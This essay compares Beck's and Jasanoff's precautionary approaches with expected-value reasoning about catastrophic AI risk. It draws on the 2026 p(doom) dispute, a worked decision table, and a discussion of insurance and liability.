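# Precautionary Humility and Expected-Value Quantification of Catastrophic AI Risk

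## The problem of deciding about catastrophes that have never happened

Precautionary humility and expected-value quantification are two approaches to decisions about catastrophes that nobody has ever observed. The best-known proponents of precautionary humility, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck and the American scholar of science and law Sheila Jasanoff, doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of such an event, so they look for other grounds for action. Expected-value quantification comes mostly from researchers on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They estimate a probability anyway and compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Advanced AI has become a test case for both approaches because some of the people who build it think it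 could kill everyone.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next ...", he wrote. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and accused both it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. According to the BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about later systems that might improve themselves. He did not describe how they would wipe people out. Maxwell (2026) adds, in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, that the 10% applies to a future without proper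 safeguards.

In the AI industry, p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's estimates show how much this ambiguity matters. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, recalls that Hubinger once put his "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That is far from his newer figure, but the two aren't directly comparable, because existential risk covers more than extinction and the older figure had no ten-year limit.

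The most prominent objection was that the probabilities had no evidence behind them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argued that rain forecasts draw on physics and long weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a century of aviation data, but that extinction by AI has no baseline. Published figures range from the 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to over 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and she took that spread as what one would expect of made-up numbers. Her own essay quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" and later changes it to "by 2030", which shows how easily a forecast's deadline can shift in retelling. Wright also suspected company leaders of using their stated probabilities of apocalypse to justify building the technology themselves.

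Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, said in a BBC interview on 9 September that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but then said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026), his reason is that humanity has never before created beings that may soon be smarter than itself. A month earlier, he had told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

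These remarks are partly compatible. Someone can think that the evidence doesn't rule out 10% and that no method leads to that figure. But 凤凰网科技's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the BBC interview, reports that Hinton also dismissed a figure of 1% as foolish, which would require more knowledge than "nobody really knows" allows. Six weeks later, the headline of Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) quoted him as seeing a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". The headline gives no deadline, so readers cannot tell from it whether he had changed his mind or was answering a different question.

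Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's usual range of 10% to 20% on a podcast on 23 September. He said it was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions do harm, for instance by frightening young people away from college. Reports disagree about which event the range covers. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as a chance of societal collapse, while *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton replied in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

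The critics are right that no record of past cases supports 10%, but no record supports 0.01% either, so the lack of a record does not show that the true figure is lower. Waiting to see what happens is not a useful test, because nobody would be left to learn from the result if humanity died out. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by having them define the event, set a deadline and wait, and calls this method "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans.

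Hinton's bus analogy does not quite answer the critics, because buses have crash rates and a passenger who hears "10%" assumes it is one. A passenger who smells burning brakes has no crash rate to consult but may still sensibly stay off the bus. The dispute is over whether that passenger needs a number to decide, which economists have debated for a century.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two words often used interchangeably. A champagne maker faces risk because he cannot tell which bottles will burst in the cellar, but knows from experience roughly what share will. He can therefore treat the breakage as an ordinary cost or insure against it. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped with past cases, such as the prospects of a new kind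 of business. No insurer can price such uncertainty, and Knight thought that profit was the reward for bearing it.

John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937, in an article defending his *General Theory*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain and the weather is only moderately so, but the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention are uncertain. He wrote of such things, "We simply do not know," in a passage that *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) quotes at length. Keynes observed that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation, with every prospect multiplied by its probability. In practice they assume that the present will continue, or they copy what everyone else believes.

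Later writers added a third category, and the three terms now divide up like this:

- **Risk**: the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
- **Uncertainty**: the decision-maker knows the outcomes but not the probabilities.
- **Ignorance**: even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

Chlorofluorocarbons, the coolants once common in refrigerators, are a standard case of ignorance. Beck notes that about forty-five years passed between their discovery and the 1974 hypothesis that they destroy the ozone layer. A careful analyst in 1930 would have left ozone loss off the list of risks entirely, rather than giving it too low a probability. Ignorance can also accompany an excellent forecast. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe computer company who had carefully projected world demand for computing power. Their totals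 might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not considered whether the power would be in mainframes, laptops or game consoles, and their business depended on that.

Many statisticians and decision theorists reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) treats a probability as a degree of belief, which shows in the bets a person would accept. On this view, anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had a probability for everything, including copper prices and extinction. Savage's followers would call Hubinger's 10% a legitimate probability based on thin evidence, while Knight's followers would say that the thinness of the evidence is the important part and that the figure hides it.

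An example with two urns makes the disagreement easier to see. One urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black. The other holds a hundred balls, red and black, in a mixture that nobody has disclosed. A player who has to name the chance of drawing red might say one half for both. Now let her draw twenty times from each, putting the ball back every time, and suppose that every ball is red. For the urn with the known mixture she should still say one half, surprised as she may be. For the other she should conclude that most of the balls are red. Her first "one half" described randomness, which no amount of study would have removed. Her second described her own lack of knowledge, and twenty draws were enough to change it. (The technical words are aleatory for randomness and epistemic for lack of knowledge.)

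Whether a future AI system will stay under human control looks mostly like the undisclosed mixture. Chance plays some part, but much depends on how the developers train the system and who runs it, which researchers could in principle find out. A p(doom) of 10% therefore mainly reflects how little the person giving it knows. Good experiments could raise or lower it a lot, and a large revision would not necessarily mean that the earlier figure was careless. Waiting before training an AI system might also teach its developers a good deal if they use the time to investigate, whereas waiting at a roulette table teaches a gambler nothing about the next spin.

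### Two traditions

The sceptical tradition grew out of particular failures of expert reassurance. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of north-west England, and British officials expected to restrict sheep sales there for about three weeks. Restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012. The forecast was wrong partly because scientists had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, and the hills are peaty. During the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease, British ministers insisted that beef was safe, and one offered his small daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government conceded a probable link to a fatal brain disease in people. The dispute over genetically modified crops that followed concerned long-term effects that no trial had run long enough to show. Sociologists of risk and scholars in science and technology studies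 (STS), the study of how people make, use and govern scientific knowledge, concluded from these episodes that official risk figures rested on assumptions that outsiders could have challenged, and that the figures made those assumptions hard to see. Beck generalised this lesson into a theory of modern society, and Jasanoff turned it into a set of methods she called technologies of humility.

Existential-risk research began with a different worry, that hardly anyone was studying the largest disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that humanity cannot handle such risks by trial and error, because no one would be left to learn from the error. He also gave his subjective opinion that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord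 estimated the probability of each hazard over the next hundred years, including about one in ten for AI that does not share human aims. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The argument for stating such figures anyway is that a government has to divide a limited budget between asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI, and its choice implies a view of their relative likelihood even if no one writes that view down.

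Humility and precaution often appear together in the sceptical tradition, but humility concerns what people can know and precaution concerns what they should do. Hinton's bus example is precautionary but not very humble, because he derives a warning from a number. Huang rejects the number, but asks others to stop alarming people instead of calling for precaution. Doubt about forecasts does not by itself justify holding back, nor does it justify going ahead, since, as Beck says, the option that relies on there being no danger "is equally based on not-knowing".

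Views differ within each tradition. Beck holds that the new dangers are incalculable in principle, while Jasanoff mostly wants to supplement calculation with other kinds of inquiry. In the expected-value tradition, Bostrom recommends maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome as a rule of thumb, which can conflict with maximising expected value when a small extra danger brings a large extra benefit.

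### A decision table

In a small example of the disagreement, a laboratory can train a powerful new AI system now or wait a year. The system will turn out to be either controllable or uncontrollable. The numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| | System is controllable | System is not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Train now | +10 | −1,000 |
| Wait a year | +6 | −400 |

Waiting a year gives up 4 units of benefit if the system is controllable. If it is not, the year of preparation cuts the loss from 1,000 to 400, which is still a disaster. The example assumes that the year reduces the size of the loss but not its probability, a simplification that real laboratories would dispute.

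If training now were better in both columns, or worse in both, nobody would need a probability. It is better in one and worse in the other. Write *p* for the probability that the system is not controllable. The expected values are then:

- Train now: 10 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p* = 10 − 1,010*p*
- Wait a year: 6 × (1 − *p*) − 400 × *p* = 6 − 406*p*

At a *p* of 10%, training now comes to −91 and waiting to −34.6. At 1%, the values are −0.1 and about +1.9, so waiting is still better. At 0.1%, they are about +9.0 and +5.6, so training is now better. The two options are equal when 604*p* = 4, which is a *p* of roughly 0.66%.

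The public disagreement over whether the chance is 1% or 10% would therefore make no difference to this laboratory, which should wait in either case if it goes by expected value. It would need to know whether *p* is above or below 0.66%, which is very hard to learn about something that has never happened. To be 95% confident that a failure rate was below 0.66%, an engineer would need about 450 independent trials without a failure. The laboratory cannot run these trials, because the first failure would mean a loss of 1,000.

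When nothing favours either column, a natural fallback is to split the probability evenly, but this makes *p* depend on the number of columns. With two columns, *p* is one half, which gives −495 for training now and −197 for waiting. Dividing "controllable" into "easily controllable" and "controllable with effort" lowers *p* to one third, though nobody has learned anything about the system. Waiting is better at either figure here, because both are well above the 0.66% at which the two options tie. If they tied at 40% instead, the choice would depend on how someone had drawn the columns.

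The analysis so far treats the laboratory's problem as one of uncertainty, with a complete list of outcomes and options. Under ignorance, that list may be incomplete. The table has no column for the possibility that a rival might train a worse system during the year of waiting, and no row for abandoning the project. If abandoning the project is worth 0, it beats both listed options when *p* is 10%, but the laboratory would not discover this by refining its estimate of *p*.

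## Beck's argument that modern catastrophes escape calculation

Industrial societies have long quarrelled over who gets the wealth. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck (1986) argued that they were starting to quarrel just as hard over who bears the hazards of producing it. He called a society where this second quarrel has become prominent a risk society, and thought West Germany had been turning into one since the early 1970s. His doubts about probability are part of this theory. He thought experts' methods suited the accidents of an earlier age, and that applying them to newer dangers, even when the calculations were correct, mainly served to make those dangers look acceptable.

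### How the calculation breaks down

Nineteenth-century insurers could treat factory injuries as a predictable cost, much as Knight's champagne maker treated burst bottles. Employers could pay premiums that funded compensation for injured workers. In a conversation published in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner et al., 2011), Beck called insurance "the key answer" to the uncertainties of modernisation, partly because it defused a moral conflict. Employers had been blaming workers for their own injuries, and insurance made it possible to compensate them without first deciding who was guilty.

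This works for accidents with limits. The accident happens somewhere and then ends, someone can identify the victims and the cause, and money is a tolerable substitute for what they lost. In his 2006 lecture, Beck gave three features of global risks that remove these limits:

- **De-localisation**: the causes and effects spread across borders, across generations (as with nuclear waste) and along chains of events too long for anyone to trace, as in a financial crisis.
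- **Incalculability**: the consequences are hypothetical, because science keeps producing things whose effects nobody yet knows, and people also disagree about what counts as harm.
- **Non-compensability**: some losses are irreversible, so no payment afterwards could make up for them.

Beck also defines risk as the anticipation of catastrophe. Once a terrorist attack has happened, it is a catastrophe, and the risk is the next attack. Records describe only past catastrophes, and Beck thinks they can mislead. The United States was spending billions of dollars on missile defence when the hijackers of September 2001 used passenger aircraft as missiles. In his view, experience had drawn attention to the kind of danger that planners believed they could calculate.

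Of the three features, only incalculability bears directly on probability. De-localisation makes it hard to assign blame, but physicists can still calculate how fallout spreads across a continent. Non-compensability concerns how bad an outcome is, and a person can know the exact probability of an irreparable loss. Beck's best evidence for incalculability comes from cases of ignorance, such as the coolants that turned out to destroy ozone. People have already named AI extinction as an outcome and argue about how likely it is, so it is a case of uncertainty rather than ignorance, although it could come about in ways nobody has thought of.

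Beck's 1986 discussion of nuclear power makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first concerns missing knowledge. Reactor safety studies, he wrote, estimate the chance of the accidents that engineers know how to model and leave everything else as an unknown "residual risk". The second is that any probability is "too large when one accident means annihilation", which would apply even if the studies were perfect. Taken literally, this second argument rules out every option with any chance of disaster. Both options in the decision table have such a chance, so a laboratory that followed the principle could neither train now nor wait a year.

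Beck added that an accident cannot strictly refute a forecast of safety, since a one-in-a-million event may happen tomorrow. This is true, but an accident can still be strong evidence against the forecast. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a meltdown at one in a million per year and another puts it at one in a thousand. A meltdown in the first year is a thousand times more likely on the second estimate, so a sensible observer would move a long way towards it. Human extinction would leave no observer to do this, so Beck's point is stronger for extinction than for reactors.

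### Who defines a risk and who answers for it

Beck contrasts radiation, which nobody can see or smell, with the Thames of the early nineteenth century, where sailors who fell in reportedly choked on the fumes. People exposed to invisible hazards depend on instruments, theories and experts even to learn that they are in danger, which gives power to whoever decides what questions the experts ask. Beck uses the term "relations of definition" for the rules and institutions that determine what counts as a risk. He modelled it on Marx's "relations of production", meaning who owns the factories and who works in them.

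His example is a 1985 report in which West Germany's council of environmental experts found the population's exposure to lead "not dangerous on average". In the next sentence, the council acknowledged that children living near industrial emitters sometimes had dangerous concentrations. Beck replied that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. The council had calculated the average correctly, but the average was the wrong measure of the danger, so a critic who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the problem.

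The decision table is open to the same criticism. It adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, although the +10 might go mostly to the laboratory's shareholders and the −1,000 to everyone else. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck describes this as a conflict between people who decide to take an avoidable risk and people who suffer the side effects without having a say in the decision.

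Beck uses the term "organised irresponsibility" for an arrangement in which many institutions each have some responsibility for a danger but none has to answer for it. His early example was pesticides in the soil. Farmers spread the chemicals because European farm policy pushed them into intensive production, manufacturers held valid licences, the authorities had issued those licences on scientific advice, and the scientists did not use the chemicals themselves. Each group could blame another. Something similar can happen when an AI product fails. Kusche (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, notes that most AI systems include components and code that their developers did not write, which can make it extremely difficult to trace a malfunction to a particular producer.

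### The insurance test

Beck thought a practical test of whether a hazard was calculable was whether private insurers would cover it. In *World Risk Society and Manufactured Uncertainties*, he reserves the word "risks" for what actuaries can determine precisely and insurers can cover financially. In 1986 he wrote that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". The test is attractive because insurers lose money when they are wrong, so their refusal seems better evidence than assurances from a minister or an engineer.

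Beck's nuclear example is not quite right, because reactors did have private insurance. According to a Cato Institute analysis, American law in the early 2000s required each reactor operator to carry $200 million of primary liability insurance, and all operators together to share any damage above that, up to a total of about $9.5 billion. Beck's defenders can reply that an accident could cost far more than this ceiling. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion, or about twenty times as much. Private insurance for reactors existed because the law had capped liability, which excluded the part of the loss that worried Beck.

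Sociologists who studied insurers found a larger problem with Beck's argument, because insurers often do without the statistics he thought they needed. The destruction of the World Trade Center had no useful precedent, yet Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that the insurance system compensated the losses reasonably well. Insurers and the American government then reorganised the market so that terrorism cover continued in many places. These findings challenge many of Beck's claims, but Ericson and Doyle also describe a fragile system in which insurers' own reactions to uncertainty caused shortages of cover and left some customers out. The government played a large part through a law of November 2002, which Kunreuther (2004) describes in *Policy watch*. The law provided up to $100 billion of commercial cover by splitting losses between insurers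 and the state, at first only until the end of 2005.

Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have also passed catastrophe losses on to investors, for example through catastrophe bonds. These bonds pay a high rate of interest, but investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, examined such schemes but did not conclude that they refuted Beck. He attributed them both to a real fear that catastrophes were becoming uninsurable and to the ingenuity of financiers, and he questioned how long they would last.

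In a less dramatic case, some insurers have stopped selling policies and remain in business only to pay old claims. Other firms will take on those claims for a price, although nobody knows how large the claims will be. A review on the legal site Jotwell credits the law professor Tom Baker with showing that this trade has grown and become more effective, despite the uncertain probabilities. The history of insurance also counts against Beck. In *Revisiting Risk Society*, Uwe Lübken traces insurance to contracts between Genoese sea traders in the fourteenth century, about three hundred years before anyone worked out a mathematics of probability.

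Campbell and Currie (2006), in *Against Beck*, went further and called his criticisms of risk analysis groundless. They charged him with distorting the use of probability, misunderstanding basic facts about insurance and equating risk with the perception of risk. Beck's 2006 lecture lends some support to the last charge. He says there that without symbols and mass media risks "are nothing at all", yet radiation injures people who have never heard of it. Beck can answer that by "risk" he means anticipation, and that he does not doubt that catastrophes are real. But then he and the risk analysts are using the word for different things, and his remarks about anticipation cannot show that the analysts' probabilities are wrong.

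The insurance test fails as a test of calculability because insurers may refuse to cover a loss even when they know how often it will occur. They may fear that thousands of customers will claim on the same day, or that one claim will exceed all their capital. For example, astronomers can estimate from craters and sky surveys how often an asteroid big enough to end civilisation hits the Earth, but no company could pay for the damage.

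### Insurers and artificial intelligence

Insurers have been reducing their cover for AI. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in the United States, and no replacement cover from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that the industry seemed to be preparing more exclusions. By November, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes. Many other policies do not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, warned that this leaves claims open to dispute.

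Most of these exclusions concern ordinary business losses, such as bad advice from a chatbot, so they are weak evidence for Beck's argument. A shortage of claims records could explain them, and that shortage may be temporary. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays out if an AI tool performs much worse than it did when first assessed. They can price this risk because a customer can run a chatbot thousands of times and count the errors, which nobody can do with the loss of human control over AI.

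Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public comes closer to what Beck had in mind. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Zeballos-Roig adds in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that a single insurer may not have enough capacity. The warning concerns the size of the loss, so it would hold even if everyone agreed on the probability. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is far smaller than the loss from any catastrophe. Insurability is no use as a test for extinction, because nobody would be left to make or pay a claim.

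Insurance matters more for the question of who bears the loss. Suppose the laboratory in the decision table has assets worth 50 units and can lose no more than that, however great the disaster. With *p* as before, the laboratory's own expected values are:

- Train now: 10 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 10 − 60*p*
- Wait a year: 6 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 6 − 56*p*

Training now is ahead by 4 − 4*p*, which is positive at every probability below 100%. The year of preparation would spare the world 600 units of loss but spare the laboratory none, so even a laboratory that fully accepted that *p* was 50% would make more by going ahead. Beck's organised irresponsibility can therefore arise even when no one hides or misjudges the danger.

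Several proposals from 2024 to 2026 would put more of the loss back on the developers:

- Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, takes nuclear power as a successful precedent for the liability and insurance of companies that develop the most advanced models.
- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a mutual insurer, funded by the AI companies themselves, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents.
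- Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the federal government to have the most severe AI risks priced, as it has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.
- Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants government help for the insurance market, but chiefly so that businesses will adopt AI faster.

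If the laboratory had to buy cover for its whole loss, at a premium equal to the expected loss, its threshold would return to the 0.66% that holds for everyone together. A ceiling on liability could undo this. If the ceiling were below 400 units, the laboratory would lose the same amount whether it waited or not, so it would still prefer to train now. The insurer would also need a *p* to set the premium. Carpenter's exercise would make somebody state one, but insurers can agree on a price without knowing the true probability. The proposals could improve developers' incentives for disasters that leave survivors and solvent insurers, but they offer little against extinction.

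### Acting on what nobody knows

If people cannot learn from experience which catastrophes to expect, Beck says, they must decide about risk using imagination, suspicion, fiction and fear as well as knowledge. He quotes François Ewald, a French theorist of insurance, who compares precaution to the method of doubt in Descartes's *Meditations*. Descartes imagined a malicious demon bent on deceiving him and asked what he could still be sure of. In Ewald's version, anyone about to act must imagine that the demon has hidden something terrible in an apparently innocent enterprise. But Beck warns that this blurs the line between reason and hysteria, and that politicians will tend to overreact because doing nothing would hurt them more.

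Beck's own example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its advocates argued that Saddam Hussein might pass chemical or nuclear weapons to terrorists. Nobody could rule this out, and the harm would have been irreparable, so the argument fit Beck's account of reasoning about global risks. The invaders found no stockpiles, and Beck later wrote that the war had spread the terrorist violence it was meant to prevent. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney made a similar argument, saying that if there was a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were a certainty.

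For Beck, doing nothing would also have rested on ignorance, since terrorists might have obtained such weapons. AI policy faces the same difficulty. Fear of an uncontrollable system might justify a pause in development, or even force. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Fear that a hostile country will build the system first might justify building it faster. Any of these policies could have the hidden, disastrous consequence that Ewald's demon represents, and imagining the worst helps to choose between them only if someone also asks how likely each one is to go wrong. Beck's theory has a serious gap here because he has given up the usual means of comparing them.

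Beck's recommendations instead concern who makes the decisions. He argues that no country can manage a global risk alone, so states should cooperate across borders out of self-interest, which he calls cosmopolitan realpolitik. He wants a law of global risk that gives people who may suffer the side effects of a decision, including people abroad, a say in it. He also wants to separate military power from the power to declare its use legitimate, which he would leave to bodies such as the United Nations. Under that arrangement, the United States could not have decided on its own what danger Iraq posed. In 2006 he listed artificial intelligence, genetic modification and communications technology among the things that could let private individuals wage war unless governments soon acted globally.

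A procedure like this might filter out some bad arguments, since people who expect to be bombed are likely to question the case for bombing, but it does not guarantee a good decision, or any decision. Heike Egner, in *Revisiting Risk Society*, called Beck's slogan "cooperate or fail" optimistic if not naive, because countries disagree about what would count as failing. After Fukushima, Germany turned sharply against nuclear power while France and the United States did not. Beck would advise letting people besides the laboratory's managers help fill in the numbers in the decision table and add missing rows, such as abandoning the project. They would still need a rule for choosing a row, which Beck does not supply.

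### Sociologists on AI as a risk

Kusche gives the more useful sociological account of AI risk, although she starts from Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist whom Beck criticised. In Luhmann's terms, a possible harm is a risk for the people whose decision might cause it and a danger for everybody else. Kusche also distinguishes non-knowledge that researchers can specify, as a question that further study might answer, from non-knowledge that is unspecified. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops appealed to the unspecified kind when they rejected those technologies outright.

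She argues that official talk of "AI risk" turns the second kind into the first. In 2020, for example, a German group proposed an ethics label for AI systems, with measurable indicators for each value, and a grid for ranking uses by potential harm. The group called for deliberation but expected well-informed specialists to do most of it. Political disagreements about which values matter then look like technical problems. Kusche also describes a spillover effect in which risk estimates made without data gain credibility from fields such as car insurance, where data are plentiful. She was not writing about p(doom), but Hinton's comparison with a bus crash is a good example of this effect.

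Some of her account is out of date. In 2023 she saw no public conflict over AI like the one over nuclear power, and thought that fears about AI did not centre on technological disasters, but the quarrel of September 2026 was about extinction. Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society*, applies Beck's theory to AI, but he asks whether machines will displace human relationships and weaken people's ability to reason. These concerns fit Beck's theme of a society endangered by its own inventions, but have little to do with whether anyone can calculate a catastrophe.

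Beck's theory fits advanced AI poorly in at least two respects. First, he mostly described industries and officials who played down a danger while outsiders tried to expose it. With AI, some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the systems, so companies can also use their power to define risks by emphasizing a danger. A company that describes extinction as the main risk may draw attention away from harms it is already causing, or present itself as the only safe developer. Second, Beck's hopes for politics rest largely on disasters that people survive. He thought that Chernobyl, Hurricane Katrina and the 2004 tsunami had shocked the public into seeing what institutions had hidden, and that such shocks could push hostile countries to cooperate. A smaller AI accident might do the same, but to prevent extinction, countries would have to cooperate before the disaster happened.

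## Jasanoff's technologies of humility and what they ask about AI

Beck said little about what an official or a company should do differently after accepting that a catastrophe is incalculable. Sheila Jasanoff, who trained as an environmental lawyer and teaches at Harvard, is more practical. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she proposes four questions to ask about almost any project meant to change society, and she wants citizens as well as experts to help answer them. Her "technologies" are methods, or preferably institutional habits of thought, for dealing with what nobody can predict or control.

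### Three faults in methods of prediction

Jasanoff calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and similar methods "technologies of hubris". She objects first that they concentrate on what analysts already know, so people mistake a thorough calculation for a complete one. For example, an analyst can calculate the decision table's expected values precisely without noticing that the table leaves out the rival laboratory.

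Her second complaint is that these methods close off political debate. When an agency publishes a cost-benefit analysis and invites comments, it can easily use a comment about costs or benefits, but someone who thinks the project has the wrong aim has no obvious place to say so. Experts also decide which questions count as technical, so their value judgements may never come up for discussion. This is close to what Beck meant by "relations of definition".

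The third fault is that analysts tend to absorb only the lessons that fit their starting assumptions. Toxicologists have kept refining their tests of individual chemicals, but people eat, breathe and touch many chemicals at once. A thousand chemicals make 499,500 possible pairs, too many to test, but Jasanoff objects that regulators went on to treat the combinations as irrelevant because they were too messy to analyse.

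Her other example is Bhopal, in India, where an American-designed chemical plant leaked methyl isocyanate in 1984 and killed thousands of people. The international chemical industry responded by improving its internal accounting and risk communication, but it developed no new method for assessing what happens when a company moves a dangerous process into a very different industrial culture. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service on the night of the leak, which an engineer who studied only the design would not have expected.

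AI developers could make the toxicologists' mistake by testing one copy of a model with one user, when customers will run thousands of copies that exchange messages. Repeating the test would not uncover a fault that appears only when copies interact.

A defender of prediction can reply that these are the faults of bad analysts, and that a good one would add a column for the rival laboratory and test some of the combinations. But somebody has to notice that the column is missing, and the people who drew the table are not always the most likely to notice. Jasanoff's case for involving outsiders depends mostly on this point, and it doesn't require her to believe that prediction is useless.

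### Four questions to set beside a forecast

Jasanoff took her four "focal points" from studies of technological disasters and of scientific advice to governments:

- **Framing**: what is the purpose? A policy that defines the problem as the toxicity of single chemicals will not produce knowledge about mixtures.
- **Vulnerability**: who will be hurt? Analysts usually sort people by physical traits such as age, and overlook the history, places and social ties that help some of them cope.
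- **Distribution**: who benefits? New technologies can move wealth and power between groups even when they work as intended.
- **Learning**: how can we know? Even when everyone agrees that something failed, they may disagree about why.

The sociologist Eric Klinenberg's *Heat Wave* (2002) shows why the social side of vulnerability matters. In July 1995 extreme heat killed hundreds of people in Chicago. Two neighbouring districts, North and South Lawndale, had similar numbers of poor old people living alone, but the death rate in North Lawndale was about ten times as high. Klinenberg attributed much of the difference to street life. Old people in South Lawndale had busy shops to walk to, while many in North Lawndale were afraid to go out. A forecast based on temperature and age would have predicted similar death rates in the two districts.

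Jasanoff illustrates the question of distribution with a dispute over seeds. In 1998 the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land patented a technique that would make crops produce sterile seed, which farmers could not save to plant the next year. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, a campaigning group named the technique "Terminator" and organised worldwide opposition. Monsanto backed down while the product was still years from sale. The campaigners did not need to estimate a probability of harm, because poor farmers would have lost out if the product worked as intended. But they were campaigning for publicity rather than carefully assessing the product, and the same tactics could stop a useful one.

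Jasanoff says she wants technologies of humility "to complement the predictive approaches". An agency that followed her advice would still test chemicals and model the climate. Unlike Beck, she can use a good forecast and ask what it leaves out.

### Indeterminacy and ambiguity

Two other scholars in science and technology studies have described more exactly what a forecast can leave out. Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, added indeterminacy to the familiar categories of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. An outcome is indeterminate when it depends on conditions and behaviour that nobody has fixed yet. In one of Wynne's examples, British government advisers considered the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if workers used it as directed. Farm workers replied that they often lacked proper protective clothing and had to spray in unsuitable weather. Even if the advisers' toxicology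 was entirely correct, their conclusion assumed working conditions that rarely existed on real farms.

Indeterminacy also complicates the comparison between a future AI system and an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. The urn's mixture is already fixed, but the risk from a future AI system depends partly on decisions people have not yet made, and they will make some of those decisions after hearing the forecast.

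Suppose that the chance of an uncontrollable system, *p*, is 0.4% if the laboratory's staff follow every safety procedure and 2% if they cut corners to meet a deadline. The overall *p* stays below the tie point of 0.66% only if the chance that the staff follow the procedures is above about 84%. Indeterminacy doesn't prevent this calculation, but whether the staff meet that threshold depends more on the laboratory's managers and deadlines than on its software. Engineers could not learn the chance that staff follow the procedures by testing the model, and managers could quickly change it by moving the deadline.

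In *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, Wynne (2019) recounts a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a British government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that advised on genetically modified organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair replied, "Which unknowns?" and added that scientists had to be specific.

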